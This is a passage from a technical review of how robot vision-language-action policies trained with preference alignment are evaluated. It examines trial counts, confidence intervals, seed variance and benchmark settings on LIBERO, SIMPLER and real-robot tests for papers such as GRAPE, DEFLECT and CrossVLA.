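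Newer policies have far exceeded these robustness scores. SmoothVLA's best policy succeeded 16.1% of the time under changed lighting. *CogACT2* (2026) lists π0.5 at 96.2% for the same kind of change and at 84.4% across all of LIBERO-Plus. It is unknown whether a smoothness preference would still help a policy that strong.

### The strongest evaluation: DEFLECT

DEFLECT addresses the delay while a large policy computes its next chunk of actions. Many robots keep executing the previous chunk in the meantime, so the scene may have changed by the time the new one is ready. A cup on a conveyor belt, for example, will have moved. On an RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card, π0.5 takes 57 milliseconds to compute a chunk, which rounds up to two control steps at 30 steps per second. On the weaker RTX 5070, it takes five steps.

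Zhu and colleagues create preferences from recorded demonstrations. A frozen copy of the SFT policy predicts one action chunk from an image and another from an image one to four steps later. Training marks the chunk from the later image as preferred. The policy learns to favour that chunk while seeing only the input it would have when deployed, which teaches it to anticipate movement. The label depends only on which image is newer, and nobody checks which chunk works better.

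The tests on LIBERO with GR00T N1.7 show how much of the gain comes from the comparison itself. Each policy in the table ran 500 trials per suite at each delay from one to four steps.

| Training after the first SFT | Average success | Success at a four-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.20% | 50.40% |
| More SFT on the demonstrations | 78.71% | 62.25% |
| SFT plus imitation of the preferred chunks | 82.91% | 65.75% |
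| Preference training with random labels | 75.14% | 53.20% |
| Preference training with reversed labels | 62.13% | 36.50% |
| DEFLECT | 85.76% | 73.10% |

The main reported gain is 22.7 points at a four-step delay. More supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations accounts for 11.85 of those points, over half. Imitating the preferred chunks adds 3.5, and comparing preferred chunks with rejected ones adds the remaining 7.35.

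The 7.35-point gain still looks real for these trained policies, with a simple 95% interval of about 4.5 to 10.2 points. Averaged over all four delays, DEFLECT's advantage over imitating the preferred chunks is 2.85 points, with an interval of about 1.7 to 4.0. At a one-step delay, imitation did better, with 95.20% against DEFLECT's 93.60%.

The policy was learning from the order of the images. Training with random labels did worse than more SFT, and training with reversed labels made the policy much worse than it had been at the start. The preference loss is therefore unlikely to have helped merely by adding variety or further training, because then it should have helped with any labels.

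These intervals leave out variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues do not report repeating any training with a new seed, and three seeds of one recipe in *HIVE-Bench* differed by as much as 4.1 points. A 2.85-point advantage could therefore be due to the choice of seed, though 7.35 points would be harder to explain that way. The evidence for a real gain is stronger because DEFLECT improved every policy they tried. Average success rose by 10.49 points for SmolVLA and by 0.74 for π0.5, which was already at 95.54%. On Kinetix, a set of 12 fast-moving control tasks, it rose by 2.4 points over VLASH, a training method that already allows for delay. But the comparisons with more SFT and with imitation of the preferred chunks cover only GR00T on LIBERO.

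Results on the two-armed real robot are less decisive. In one task, the robot places a cup on a moving conveyor and retrieves it. A standard π0.5 policy succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, VLASH in 26 and DEFLECT in 29. In a harder version, where the robot also had to put the correct cube into the cup, they succeeded 14, 25 and 27 times. DEFLECT started from the VLASH policy, so it added three successes in the first task and two in the second. Differences that small could easily be chance. In a third task, DEFLECT hit an average of 13.6 pop-up targets per trial, compared with 10.4 for VLASH. That improvement is larger, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how much the counts varied.

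### A gain of two successes: CrossVLA

Liu tested whether preference training works on π0.5 and reports a mean gain of 1.15 percentage points on LIBERO. The trained policy succeeded in 196 of 200 trials (98.0%), compared with a published average of 96.85% for the SFT version of π0.5. At the published rate, 200 trials would produce about 194 successes, so the gain is two or three trials. The 95% confidence interval for 196 successes in 200 trials is 95.0% to 99.2%, which includes the published average.

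To check the test set-up, Liu ran the starting policy, the SFT version of π0.5, with the same seed and number of trials. It scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the four suites. The policy's scores were the same after preference training, so the gain over Liu's own test of the starting policy is zero.

The 1.15-point gain shows that preference training did no visible harm to a policy that was already close to perfect. That is useful to know, given how badly DEFLECT's preference loss worked without its imitation term. But it isn't evidence of improvement, so it doesn't support Liu's conclusion that the gain validates the method.

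The other half of the paper reports a larger gain from preference training, which raised OpenVLA's average from 62.75% to 73.2%. Liu tested the SFT policy in 200 trials and the final policy in 600, so a simple 95% interval for the 10.4-point gain runs from about 3 to 18 points.

Liu reports that the 600 trials covered three seeds, which changed only the simulated test conditions. The same trained policy ran under all three. On the object suite, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials under each seed, which Liu says rules out a lucky seed. The result could still reflect a lucky training run, because this policy was trained only once. Success rates from 50 trials can also be unreliable. Another policy in the paper, trained with a different adapter, scored 62% on the same suite under one seed and averaged 75% under the other two.

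The baseline is also questionable. Liu's SFT policy scored 62.75%, although OpenVLA reported an average of 76.5% on the same suites. Even after preference training, Liu's policy scored below the published SFT result. The baseline score of 53% on the long-task suite is also impossible with the stated 50 trials, since 26 successes would give 52% and 27 would give 54%.

Liu attributes the low baseline to a default setting that makes the policy choose actions more randomly, and argues that this does not affect the comparison. But it might, because further training of almost any kind could make the policy more confident in its usual actions and so reduce the harm from that randomness. A policy given more SFT, as in DEFLECT, would have tested this, but *CrossVLA* does not include one.

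### How this compares with general practice

Weak statistics are normal in the field. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 real-robot VLA papers from 2023 to 2025, including those on OpenVLA, π0 and SmolVLA. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests, which compare policies under matched conditions. Arkhangelskiy separately lists one recent exception, a Toyota Research Institute study of large behaviour models that used 50 real and 200 simulated trials per condition, formal tests and operators who did not know which policy was running. The 13 papers are mostly prominent ones, not a random sample, so the survey represents leading groups' practice better than the whole field's.

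The preference papers do slightly better on trial counts. HAPO ran 20 real trials per condition, which is at the top of the typical range, and DEFLECT ran 30, which is above it. GRAPE ran 10 per task. In simulation, VISTA and DEFLECT both ran 50 trials per LIBERO task, while *CrossVLA* ran only five per task for π0.5.

The largest improvement since 2024 is in the comparison policies. GRAPE mainly compared its policy with the SFT policy it started from. HAPO and DEFLECT also test whether imitation works equally well on the extra data, and DEFLECT tests whether the labels matter at all. Zhu and colleagues also report raw success counts for the conveyor tasks, so readers can calculate the confidence intervals that the paper omits.

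Like the 13 papers in the survey, the five preference papers still give success rates without uncertainty intervals. This matters most when comparing good policies. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, the best two policies were statistically indistinguishable, even with at least 32 episodes per object for each leading policy. Test conditions can matter as much as the policies. Moving the camera and a bin from opposite sides to the same side changed one policy's completion rate by 22 points. Arkhangelskiy therefore recommends running policies in random order in the same session, with an operator who does not know which one is active. Zhu and colleagues describe neither precaution for their real-robot trials, where DEFLECT led VLASH by two or three successes on the conveyor tasks.

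The most recent policies leave little room for improvement on standard LIBERO. *dVLA-RL* (2026) reports an average success rate of 99.7% after reinforcement learning. Future preference papers will need harder tests or a different measure of success.

Apart from *SmoothVLA*, which measures jerk, the five papers mainly use preferences to raise task performance. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether the robot behaves as the user prefers separately from whether it completes the task. Its 312 simulated tasks include putting a mug on a table with its handle facing outward, or without passing over a certain area. Current policies struggled to follow such preferences without further training, but could learn them through SFT on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour. This kind of SFT can therefore teach a robot a preference without a preference loss, and is a natural baseline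 for future work.

None of the five papers reports a collision rate. *SmoothVLA* links lower jerk to safer operation, but its evidence on collisions is a single illustrated example. The main sources for measured safety gains are GRAPE and policies trained explicitly for safety, such as SafeVLA.

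## What simulated benchmark scores can show

Most of the evidence for preference alignment comes from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SIMPLER, because a computer can run thousands of trials in the time a laboratory needs for a few dozen physical ones. More trials make a score more precise, but they do not show whether another training run would score as high, whether the gain depends on the test's settings, or whether a real robot would improve.

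### How LIBERO and SIMPLER produce a score

Each of the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite has 50 fixed starting arrangements of objects. A policy usually gets one attempt from each, for a total of 2,000 trials across the four suites, as in *DeepInsight II* (2026). A trial succeeds if a program detects that the goal has been met, such as a bowl being on a plate, before time runs out. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows 220 steps for the spatial suite and 520 for the long tasks, which is 11 and 26 seconds at LIBERO's 20 steps per second. One trial changes a suite's score by 0.2 percentage points and the overall average by 0.05.

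The 50 starting states are very similar. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) measured them for the object suite in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*. In six of the ten tasks, the object the robot has to pick up always starts in the same place. In the other four, its starting position shifts by at most 1.9 centimetres. All these positions are within 5 millimetres of positions in the training demonstrations, so a high score on this suite mostly shows that a policy can repeat a task it was trained on with the object in almost the same place.

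SIMPLER, also called SimplerEnv, simulates two real robot set-ups, one with a WidowX arm and one with a Google robot. GRAPE used the four WidowX tasks as its in-domain tests. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the official version of the WidowX test, which has 24 fixed starting states per task and 96 in total, so each trial is worth about 4 percentage points of a task's score. GRAPE's scores are consistent with 50 trials per task, so Zhang and colleagues probably did not use the official set. Time limits also vary. When Jiang and colleagues reran four policies on the block-stacking task with the standard 60-step limit, some scores differed from the published ones because several of the published tests had allowed more time.

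### When a SIMPLER score predicts a real one

SIMPLER's developers ran the same policies in simulation and on real robots, and reported a strong correlation between the two sets of success rates. This suggests that a policy that outperforms another in SIMPLER will probably also do so on the robot, but its simulated success rate may still be a poor estimate of its real one.

Ide and colleagues checked whether a harder simulated test would predict real-world rankings better. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of policy pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Scores from tests with unfamiliar object positions had the same tau as the ordinary SIMPLER score.

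Preference papers rely on the simulator to detect a change within one policy, as well as to rank very different policies correctly. There is less evidence that simulators detect such changes well. *Physical AI* cites a test on another benchmark, THE COLOSSEUM, of how one policy responded to changes in test conditions, such as new lighting. Across four tasks, the simulated and real responses agreed moderately, with the simulated responses accounting for about 61% of the variation in the real ones ($R^2$ = 0.614).

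SIMPLER's own evidence also comes from policies trained on real-robot data. The benchmark then tests whether skills learned on a real arm carry over to a simulated copy. It doesn't test this when a policy is trained inside the simulator. Jiang and colleagues showed how much this matters by training four small networks, one per WidowX task, on scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Each network has 22 million parameters and learned from 120 demonstrations that began within a few millimetres of the official starting states. Together they succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. X-VLA, a policy about 40 times as large with broad pretraining on real and simulated data, has a published score of 92 of 96. A network similar in design to the small ones but trained on real demonstrations succeeded in no trials.

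GRAPE also trained its SIMPLER policies in the simulator, in both the supervised and preference stages. The comparison with the SFT policy is still fair because both policies had the simulated demonstrations, and it shows that preference training raised success in simulation. But the evidence that SIMPLER scores agree with real-robot results does not cover policies trained in the simulator, so the evidence that GRAPE helps a real robot has to come from the Franka trials.

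### Trial noise

For two policies with success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, each tested in $n$ independent trials, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 2.7 points on LIBERO in the first version of the GRAPE paper and 5.5 points in the second. If they ran the usual 2,000 trials per policy, the standard error of each gain is about 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference, so the 2.7-point gain is only just distinguishable from chance. The 5.5-point gain is about four standard errors above zero.

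The gains from repeating GRAPE's procedure are smaller than the noise in the tests. Average success across the SIMPLER tests was 43.11% after one round, 44.77% after two and 44.92% after three. With 50 trials on each of the 19 tasks, the standard error of a difference between rounds is a little over 2 points, larger than the whole 1.8-point rise. The later rounds may have helped, but these tests were too small to show it.

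Fixed starting states do not remove this noise. Jiang and colleagues ran one policy from the same LIBERO starting states on two computers with the same model of graphics card but different processors. In all ten tasks, tiny differences in arithmetic changed the simulated physics, and in five they also changed the images and the robot's actions. In one trial, the physics differed from the first step, the images from step 54 and the actions from step 58, and by step 88 the two runs had different outcomes.

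Fixed starting states can still make comparisons more precise, because both policies face the same situations. Suppose a baseline succeeds in 475 of 500 trials and a new policy in 480. The published averages don't show which trials changed. If the new policy kept all 475 successes and added five, the improvement is fairly convincing. If it gained 25 and lost 20, the five extra successes could easily be luck.

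Jiang and colleagues used this fact to audit claims of record scores. For each claim, they worked out whether the gain over the previous best would be statistically significant under all, some or none of the possible patterns of individual outcomes. Only 19.8% of the claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SIMPLER were significant under every pattern. The shares were higher on two less crowded benchmarks, at 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0.

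*Physical AI* lists "statistical insignificance" among the audit's findings, which is too strong. The audit showed that the published averages were not enough to determine whether the other 80% of LIBERO gains were noise, though in many cases the outcomes of individual trials would be.

By the same rule, a policy that starts at around 75% on LIBERO would need a gain of about 2.5 points over 2,000 trials to be significant under every pattern. GRAPE's first reported gain would just meet that threshold. The rule is fairly lenient because it uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and assumes that each policy comes from a representative training run.

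### Luck in training

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term that ties a policy's internal features to the meaning of the instruction, which is not a form of preference alignment. Each policy was trained with three seeds, and the standard deviation across seeds was 2.2 to 3.9 points on SIMPLER and 1.2 to 1.5 points on LIBERO.

These figures combine variation between training runs with trial noise. Each seed had only 96 SIMPLER trials, which would produce a standard deviation of roughly 3.4 to 4.8 points for the three baseline policies even if every seed gave an equally good policy. The measured standard deviations for those policies were 3.2 to 3.9 points. Three seeds are too few to separate the two causes, but the combined spread is what matters when comparing reported scores. On SIMPLER, one run of a baseline and one run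 of a new method could easily differ by 5 points by chance.

Averaging over a few seeds can still leave a lot of uncertainty about the size of a gain. For the policy π0, the method raised the SIMPLER average from 36.1% to 43.8%. With three seeds per version, a simple 95% interval for that 7.7-point gain runs from about 0 to 16 points. Two other policies also improved, by 7.2 and 5.6 points, which strengthens the case for the method.

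The effect of the training seed can also be far larger. Zhu, Wu and colleagues trained a policy called VLA-Adapter on LIBERO's long tasks with three seeds, and it scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5%. Trial noise cannot explain 0 successes in 200 trials with one seed and 85 in 200 with another. The researchers used only five demonstrations per task instead of the usual 50, which may have made training unstable.

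That failed run also affected one of their main results. *NS-VLA* introduces a method that splits an instruction into steps, and compares it with VLA-Adapter on 1,200 altered LIBERO tasks. The new method solved 77 more of them, and a significance test put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at 0.000015. But the VLA-Adapter policies came from the seed that had failed on the long tasks, and they solved none of the 300 long variants. On the other 900, VLA-Adapter solved 545 and the new method 542. With a different seed, VLA-Adapter solved 31.2% of a larger set of long variants, against 47.1% for the new method, so the new method probably does have an advantage on long tasks. Zhu, Wu and colleagues disclose all of this in an appendix. The significance test was correct, but it accounted only for chance variation between trials, not for differences between training seeds.

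A preference-aligned policy normally starts from the SFT policy it is compared with, so randomness in the first training run affects both. The preference stage adds more randomness, through the attempts the robot makes and the pairs built from them. GRAPE's preference set for LIBERO came from only 20 trajectories, and a different 20 might have taught the policy something different. A single run can't show how much the result would change. GRAPE's 15-point gain on SIMPLER is about three times the typical difference between two single runs in Xu and colleagues' tests, so variation between seeds probably doesn't explain all of it. The 2.7-point gain on LIBERO is less secure.

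Choosing which saved version of a policy to report can produce a gain of similar size. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so a team can save several versions during training, test them all and report the best. Jiang and colleagues did this openly with a small network, which averaged 95.1% with the last version saved and 97.6% with the best version for each suite. On the long tasks, choosing the best version raised the score by 4.4 points. A paper that compared the best version of its aligned policy with a single version of the baseline could report a gain of several points from selection alone.

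### Settings that change the score

Ide and colleagues kept each trained policy fixed and changed one test condition at a time. They moved the target object, added irrelevant words to the instruction, and varied the execution horizon, which is the number of planned actions the robot carries out before it takes a new image. The table gives some of their results and one from Jiang and colleagues.

| Change | Policy and test | Success before | Success after | Measured by |
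|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moved 4 to 12 cm | X-VLA, LIBERO objects | 97.8% | 22.1% | Ide and colleagues |
| Target object moved 4 to 12 cm | π0.5, LIBERO objects | 98.2% | 89.5% | Ide and colleagues |
| Horizon cut from 50 actions to 10 | π0.5, LIBERO objects | 85.7% | 98.2% | Ide and colleagues |
| Horizon cut from 30 actions to 5 | X-VLA, LIBERO long tasks | 91.0% | 58.2% | Ide and colleagues |
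| Horizon cut from 30 actions to 5 | X-VLA, SIMPLER WidowX | 94% | 0% | Ide and colleagues |
| Blocks start on a support, not the table | X-VLA, SIMPLER stacking | 59.7% | 31.3% | Jiang and colleagues |

Moving an object can make a task impossible, for example by putting it out of reach. Ide and colleagues therefore kept only the new positions where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and π0.5 score almost the same on the standard test but differ by 67 points on those positions.

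Instruction wording greatly affected some policies' scores and barely affected others. Adding two neutral words to the end of a standard LIBERO instruction lowered one SmolVLA version's success rate by 76 points. That version was not ignoring the text, since it usually did the right thing when given a different task's instruction. LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark on which *SmoothVLA* reports its largest gain, adds technical parameters to 85% of its instructions. Removing them raised the scores of two SmolVLA versions by up to 51.7 points and changed those of eight other policies by at most 8.2 points.

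Testing both policies under the same settings solves only part of the problem. If a change of setting alters the aligned policy's success by $\delta_{\text{new}}$ and the baseline's by $\delta_{\text{base}}$, the measured gain changes by

$$\delta_{\text{new}}-\delta_{\text{base}}$$

The gain stays the same only if both policies respond equally. Ide and colleagues found that they often do not, although the better policy usually stayed ahead. Switching five policies from their normal 50 actions at a time to ten reversed none of the 40 comparisons among them. Claims about which policy is better are therefore more reliable than claims about how much better it is, but the headline claims of preference papers are mostly about the size of the gain. The size of DEFLECT's gain also depended on the delay in the test.

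Comparisons with scores from other papers, such as the one in *CrossVLA*, are even riskier because the settings may differ. Changing the execution horizon alone shifted π0.5's score on the object suite by 12.5 points.

The most worrying result for preference alignment is that further training can make a policy less reliable from moved positions. Ide and colleagues took a version of π0.5 already trained on LIBERO and fine-tuned it again on single tasks. On one task, success from the standard starting states stayed at 100%, while success from the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. It fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. Much of the damage came from using scripted demonstrations. With LIBERO's own human demonstrations, the average loss was 6.6 points. These experiments used imitation, so they do not show that a preference loss does the same harm. But preference training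 is also an extra round of fine-tuning on a narrow set of situations, and a standard LIBERO score would not reveal such damage.

The weakness of LIBERO's starting states is their narrow range, while the choice of the 50 states seems to matter little. When Jiang and colleagues drew new ones from the same generator and ran 10,000 trials for each of three policies, the scores moved by 0.6 points or less.

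### Little room left on LIBERO

Ordinary policies now score close to perfect on LIBERO. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists six open models with average scores between 96.52% and 98.10%. Their scores still differ most on the long tasks.

Random error in the measured success rate shrinks as the rate approaches 100%, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. The table shows the effect of a new method that halves the failure rate, with 2,000 independent trials per policy.

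| Baseline success | Largest possible gain | Gain from halving failures | That gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 points | 12.5 points | 10.3 |
| 95% | 5 points | 2.5 points | 4.2 |
| 98% | 2 points | 1 point | 2.6 |
| 99% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 1.8 |

Halving a robot's failures is a large practical improvement, but if the robot already succeeds 99% of the time, the usual LIBERO test would often miss it. A negligible gain on a strong policy, such as DEFLECT's 0.74 points on π0.5, is therefore weak evidence against a method.

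Most preference papers avoid the benchmark's ceiling by starting from OpenVLA, which scores about 75%. Their gains show that preferences can improve a policy well behind current ones, but some of the improvement may come from repairing faults that newer policies do not have.

High scores on LIBERO also require less ability than they seem to. The small network that Jiang and colleagues tested has about 90 million parameters and no large-scale robot pretraining, and it receives a task number because it can't read instructions. When they picked its best saved versions, it scored 99.0% on the spatial suite, 100% on objects, 98.8% on goals and 92.4% on long tasks. Without that selection, it still averaged 95.1%, about 15 points above GRAPE's 80.2%. A capable policy will also score well, so these results don't count against any particular policy, but they make a rise from 75% to 80% poor evidence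 of better language understanding or broader skill.

Harder benchmarks would be a more informative test of preference methods. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the same kind of small network scored 18.8%, while the best published policy scored 79.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two arms and varies the scenes much more, the figures were about 60% and 96%.

### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

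A team with a good simulator and little time on the robot can combine the two kinds of trial. The statistical technique is called prediction-powered inference. The team picks $n$ scenes at random, runs the policy in each of them on the real robot, and runs it again in a simulated copy of each scene. It then runs the policy in $N$ further simulated scenes of the same kind, where $N$ can be in the thousands. The estimate of the real success rate is

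$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S'_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-S_i)$$

Here $S'_j$ is the outcome of the $j$th extra simulated trial, and $R_i$ and $S_i$ are the real and simulated outcomes in the $i$th paired scene, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first term is the simulated success rate, which the second term corrects by the average difference between real and simulated outcomes. If the simulator overstates the success rate by 20 percentage points, the correction is about −20 points.

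The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, as long as both sets of scenes are random samples from the same range of situations. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise instead. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R-S)}{n}}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, both in simulation and in reality, and the team tests it on 50 scenes in both settings and 2,000 more only in simulation. The 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of 7.1 points. If the real and simulated outcomes disagree in 10% of the paired scenes, the combined standard error is 4.6 points, about the same as 118 real trials would give. If they disagree in 40%, the combined standard error rises to 9.0 points, and the team would do better to use the real trials alone. A refined version of the method gives the simulated outcomes a weight between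 0 and 1, so that a poor simulator has little influence.

The method therefore needs a simulator that predicts success scene by scene. SIMPLER's correlation across policies does not show that it can do this, because a simulator could rank five policies perfectly even if each policy failed in different scenes in simulation than in reality.

The resulting confidence interval applies to the real success rate of one trained policy over the range of scenes the team sampled. With few real trials, the usual formula is only approximate, and methods with an exact guarantee give wider intervals. The guarantee does not extend to new kinds of scene or to another training run.

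The correction doesn't carry over from one policy to another either. Preference training inside a simulator can teach a policy to exploit the simulator's errors, for example by favouring a grasp that holds only under simulated friction. The aligned policy would then need a larger correction than the SFT policy it started from. Measuring the gain therefore requires running both policies on the real robot in the paired scenes and applying the method to the difference between their scores. GRAPE's published trials cannot be combined in this way, because its simulated tests used a WidowX arm and its real tests used a Franka arm with different tasks.

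## How many real-robot trials a claim needs

GRAPE reports 300 trials per policy on a physical Franka arm, more than the later preference papers report. That is enough to show that its policy outperformed the SFT policy it started from, but too few to show which kinds of task improved. More trials of the same trained policy could not show whether training it again would give a similar gain.

### The uncertainty in one success rate

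A policy with a true success rate $p$ will rarely succeed in exactly that share of its trials. Over $n$ independent trials, the measured rate typically misses the true one by about one standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 7 successes in 10 trials, using 70% as the estimate of $p$, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 42% to 98%. This method is unreliable when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. Ten successes in ten trials would give a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, even though ten trials cannot prove that the policy is perfect.

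*Physical AI* recommends the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval in such cases. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate $p$ within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from $p$. For 7 successes in 10 trials, it is the 40% to 89% given earlier, and for 10 in 10 it is 72% to 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, which makes it wider, at 35% to 93% for 7 in 10.

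The same success rates can support very different conclusions depending on the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and 11 of 17, and estimated an 11% probability that the second policy was better. With ten times as many trials and almost the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero. Papers therefore need to report the counts, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands said how many trials a success rate came from.

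### Separating two policies

A comparison has to allow for noise in both success rates. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences below 10 percentage points. But when both rates are near 50% and each is measured over 100 trials, the margin of error on their difference is about 14 points, so 100 trials will often be too few.

To plan a comparison, a team chooses how often it will accept a false alarm when the policies are equally good, usually 5%, and how often it wants to detect a real difference, usually 80%. The second figure is the test's power. The number of trials each policy needs is then about

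$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two true rates and $\bar p$ is their average. For 60% and 70%, this gives the 356 trials per policy that *Physical AI* reports, or 712 in total. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.

GRAPE's in-domain result, a rise from 45% to 67.5%, came from 40 trials per policy. If those were the true rates, the formula gives 76 trials per policy as the minimum. With 40, the experiment had only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

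Underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 40 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, an observed gain has to be about 22 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 12 points, every significant gain would overstate it.

### What GRAPE's counts support

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the two policies were equally good. In the in-domain tests, GRAPE succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and the SFT policy in 18 of 40. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 7.1%, which is how often a random split of the 45 successes between the two policies would be at least this uneven. The ordinary z-test, which approximates the exact probabilities with a bell curve, gives 4.2%.

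Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, and the uncorrected z-test can be too lenient, so the conclusion should not depend on which side of 5% the p-value falls. A simple 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 44 points, so these trials suggest an improvement but leave its size very uncertain.

The table applies both tests to each of Zhang and colleagues' real-robot task categories. The final row compares GRAPE with step-wise DPO, the version of preference training that compares individual actions instead of whole attempts.

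| Tasks and comparison policy | GRAPE | Comparison policy | Fisher's test | Z-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, SFT | 27/40 | 18/40 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| Visual changes, SFT | 44/80 | 28/80 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| New objects, SFT | 21/40 | 10/40 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| Different actions, SFT | 25/70 | 17/70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Reworded instructions, SFT | 20/40 | 18/40 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Language grounding, SFT | 14/30 | 6/30 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
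| All 30 tasks, SFT | 151/300 | 97/300 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| All 30 tasks, step-wise DPO | 151/300 | 118/300 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

Over all 30 tasks, the 18-point gain over SFT (95% interval about 10 to 26 points) is far too large to attribute to chance in the trials. The 11-point gain over step-wise DPO is also unlikely to be trial noise, but its 95% interval is about 3 to 19 points, so the true gain could be small.

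The gains in the six separate categories are much less certain, partly because running six tests at the 5% level makes it more likely that at least one difference will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 for six, and none of the category gains passes under either test. The correction is strict, and the pooled result shows that GRAPE improved somewhere. But the trials do not establish a gain in any particular category, and they provide almost no evidence of one for reworded instructions.

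The two categories that contribute most to GRAPE's headline gain on unseen tasks, language grounding and new objects, both fail the corrected test.

Results on single tasks are even less certain. The biggest difference between GRAPE and step-wise DPO on any one task was 7 successes against 3, for putting corn in a bowl. The p-value for that difference is 0.18 by Fisher's test.

### Matching the starting states

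Some starting states are much easier than others. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times each from five arrangements of the shirt. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Their overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but the gap would have been large if one policy had happened to be tested on the easy arrangements and the other on the hard ones.

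Matched states also reveal changes in the laboratory. After the room was reorganised, one of the two policies failed all eight trials from arrangements where it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 trials.

When both policies start from the same states, McNemar's test can compare them pair by pair. It ignores the pairs where both succeed or both fail, since these do not favour either policy. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the new policy succeeds and $c$ the number in which only the baseline does. If the policies are equally good, each of these discordant pairs is like a coin toss, and

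$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

will exceed 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. With few discordant pairs, exact coin-toss probabilities are safer.

Pairing saves trials if the policies tend to succeed and fail from the same states. The table shows how many trials are needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, for success rates centred on 50%. The figures in the last column apply if the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs.

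| True difference | Unpaired trials per policy | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 43 | 24 |
| 20 points | 97 | 57 |
| 10 points | 392 | 234 |
| 5 points | 1,569 | 940 |

Arkhangelskiy gives 600 to 1,500 pairs for a 5-point difference, which corresponds to the two policies' outcomes differing in roughly 20% to 50% of pairs. At 50%, the outcomes are essentially unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

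Zhang and colleagues tested every policy from the same starting positions but published only the total successes per task, so nobody else can run McNemar's test on GRAPE. The totals do limit the possible p-values. In the in-domain tests, if GRAPE succeeded everywhere the SFT policy did, there were nine discordant pairs (starting positions from which only one of the two policies succeeded), all in GRAPE's favour, and the p-value is 0.004. In the least favourable case consistent with the task totals, 17 pairs favour GRAPE and 8 favour the SFT policy, and the p-value is 0.11. The evidence could therefore be strong or weak, depending on trial outcomes that the team recorded but did not publish.

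The missing outcomes matter less over all 30 tasks. Even in their least favourable arrangement, the p-value is below 0.001 against SFT and about 0.03 against step-wise DPO.

### Ten trials of one task are not ten tasks

All the tests so far assume that trials are independent. Repeated trials of one task form what statisticians call a cluster. They share the same object, instruction and often difficulty, so they give less information about general performance than the same number of trials spread over many tasks.

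The dependence between jobs is extreme in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial jobs, because the robot does one job after another without a reset, so a mistake in one can spoil the next. The paper recommends treating a whole run as the unit of evidence, or modelling the dependence, and warns that the usual statistical corrections are unreliable when there are few runs.

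Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give a formula for the cost of clustering. If a robot makes $J$ attempts at each task in each of $K$ randomly chosen scenes, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}+B/J}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}$ measures how much the true success rate varies between scenes, and $B$ measures the luck in single attempts. More attempts per scene reduce only the second term.

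Suppose a policy's success rate averages 50% across scenes, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each scene has one task. A team with time for 300 trials could run 100 in each of three scenes, ten in each of 30, or one in each of 300. The standard errors of the average would be about 12, 4.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. A team that treated the trials as independent would report about 2.9 points in all three cases.

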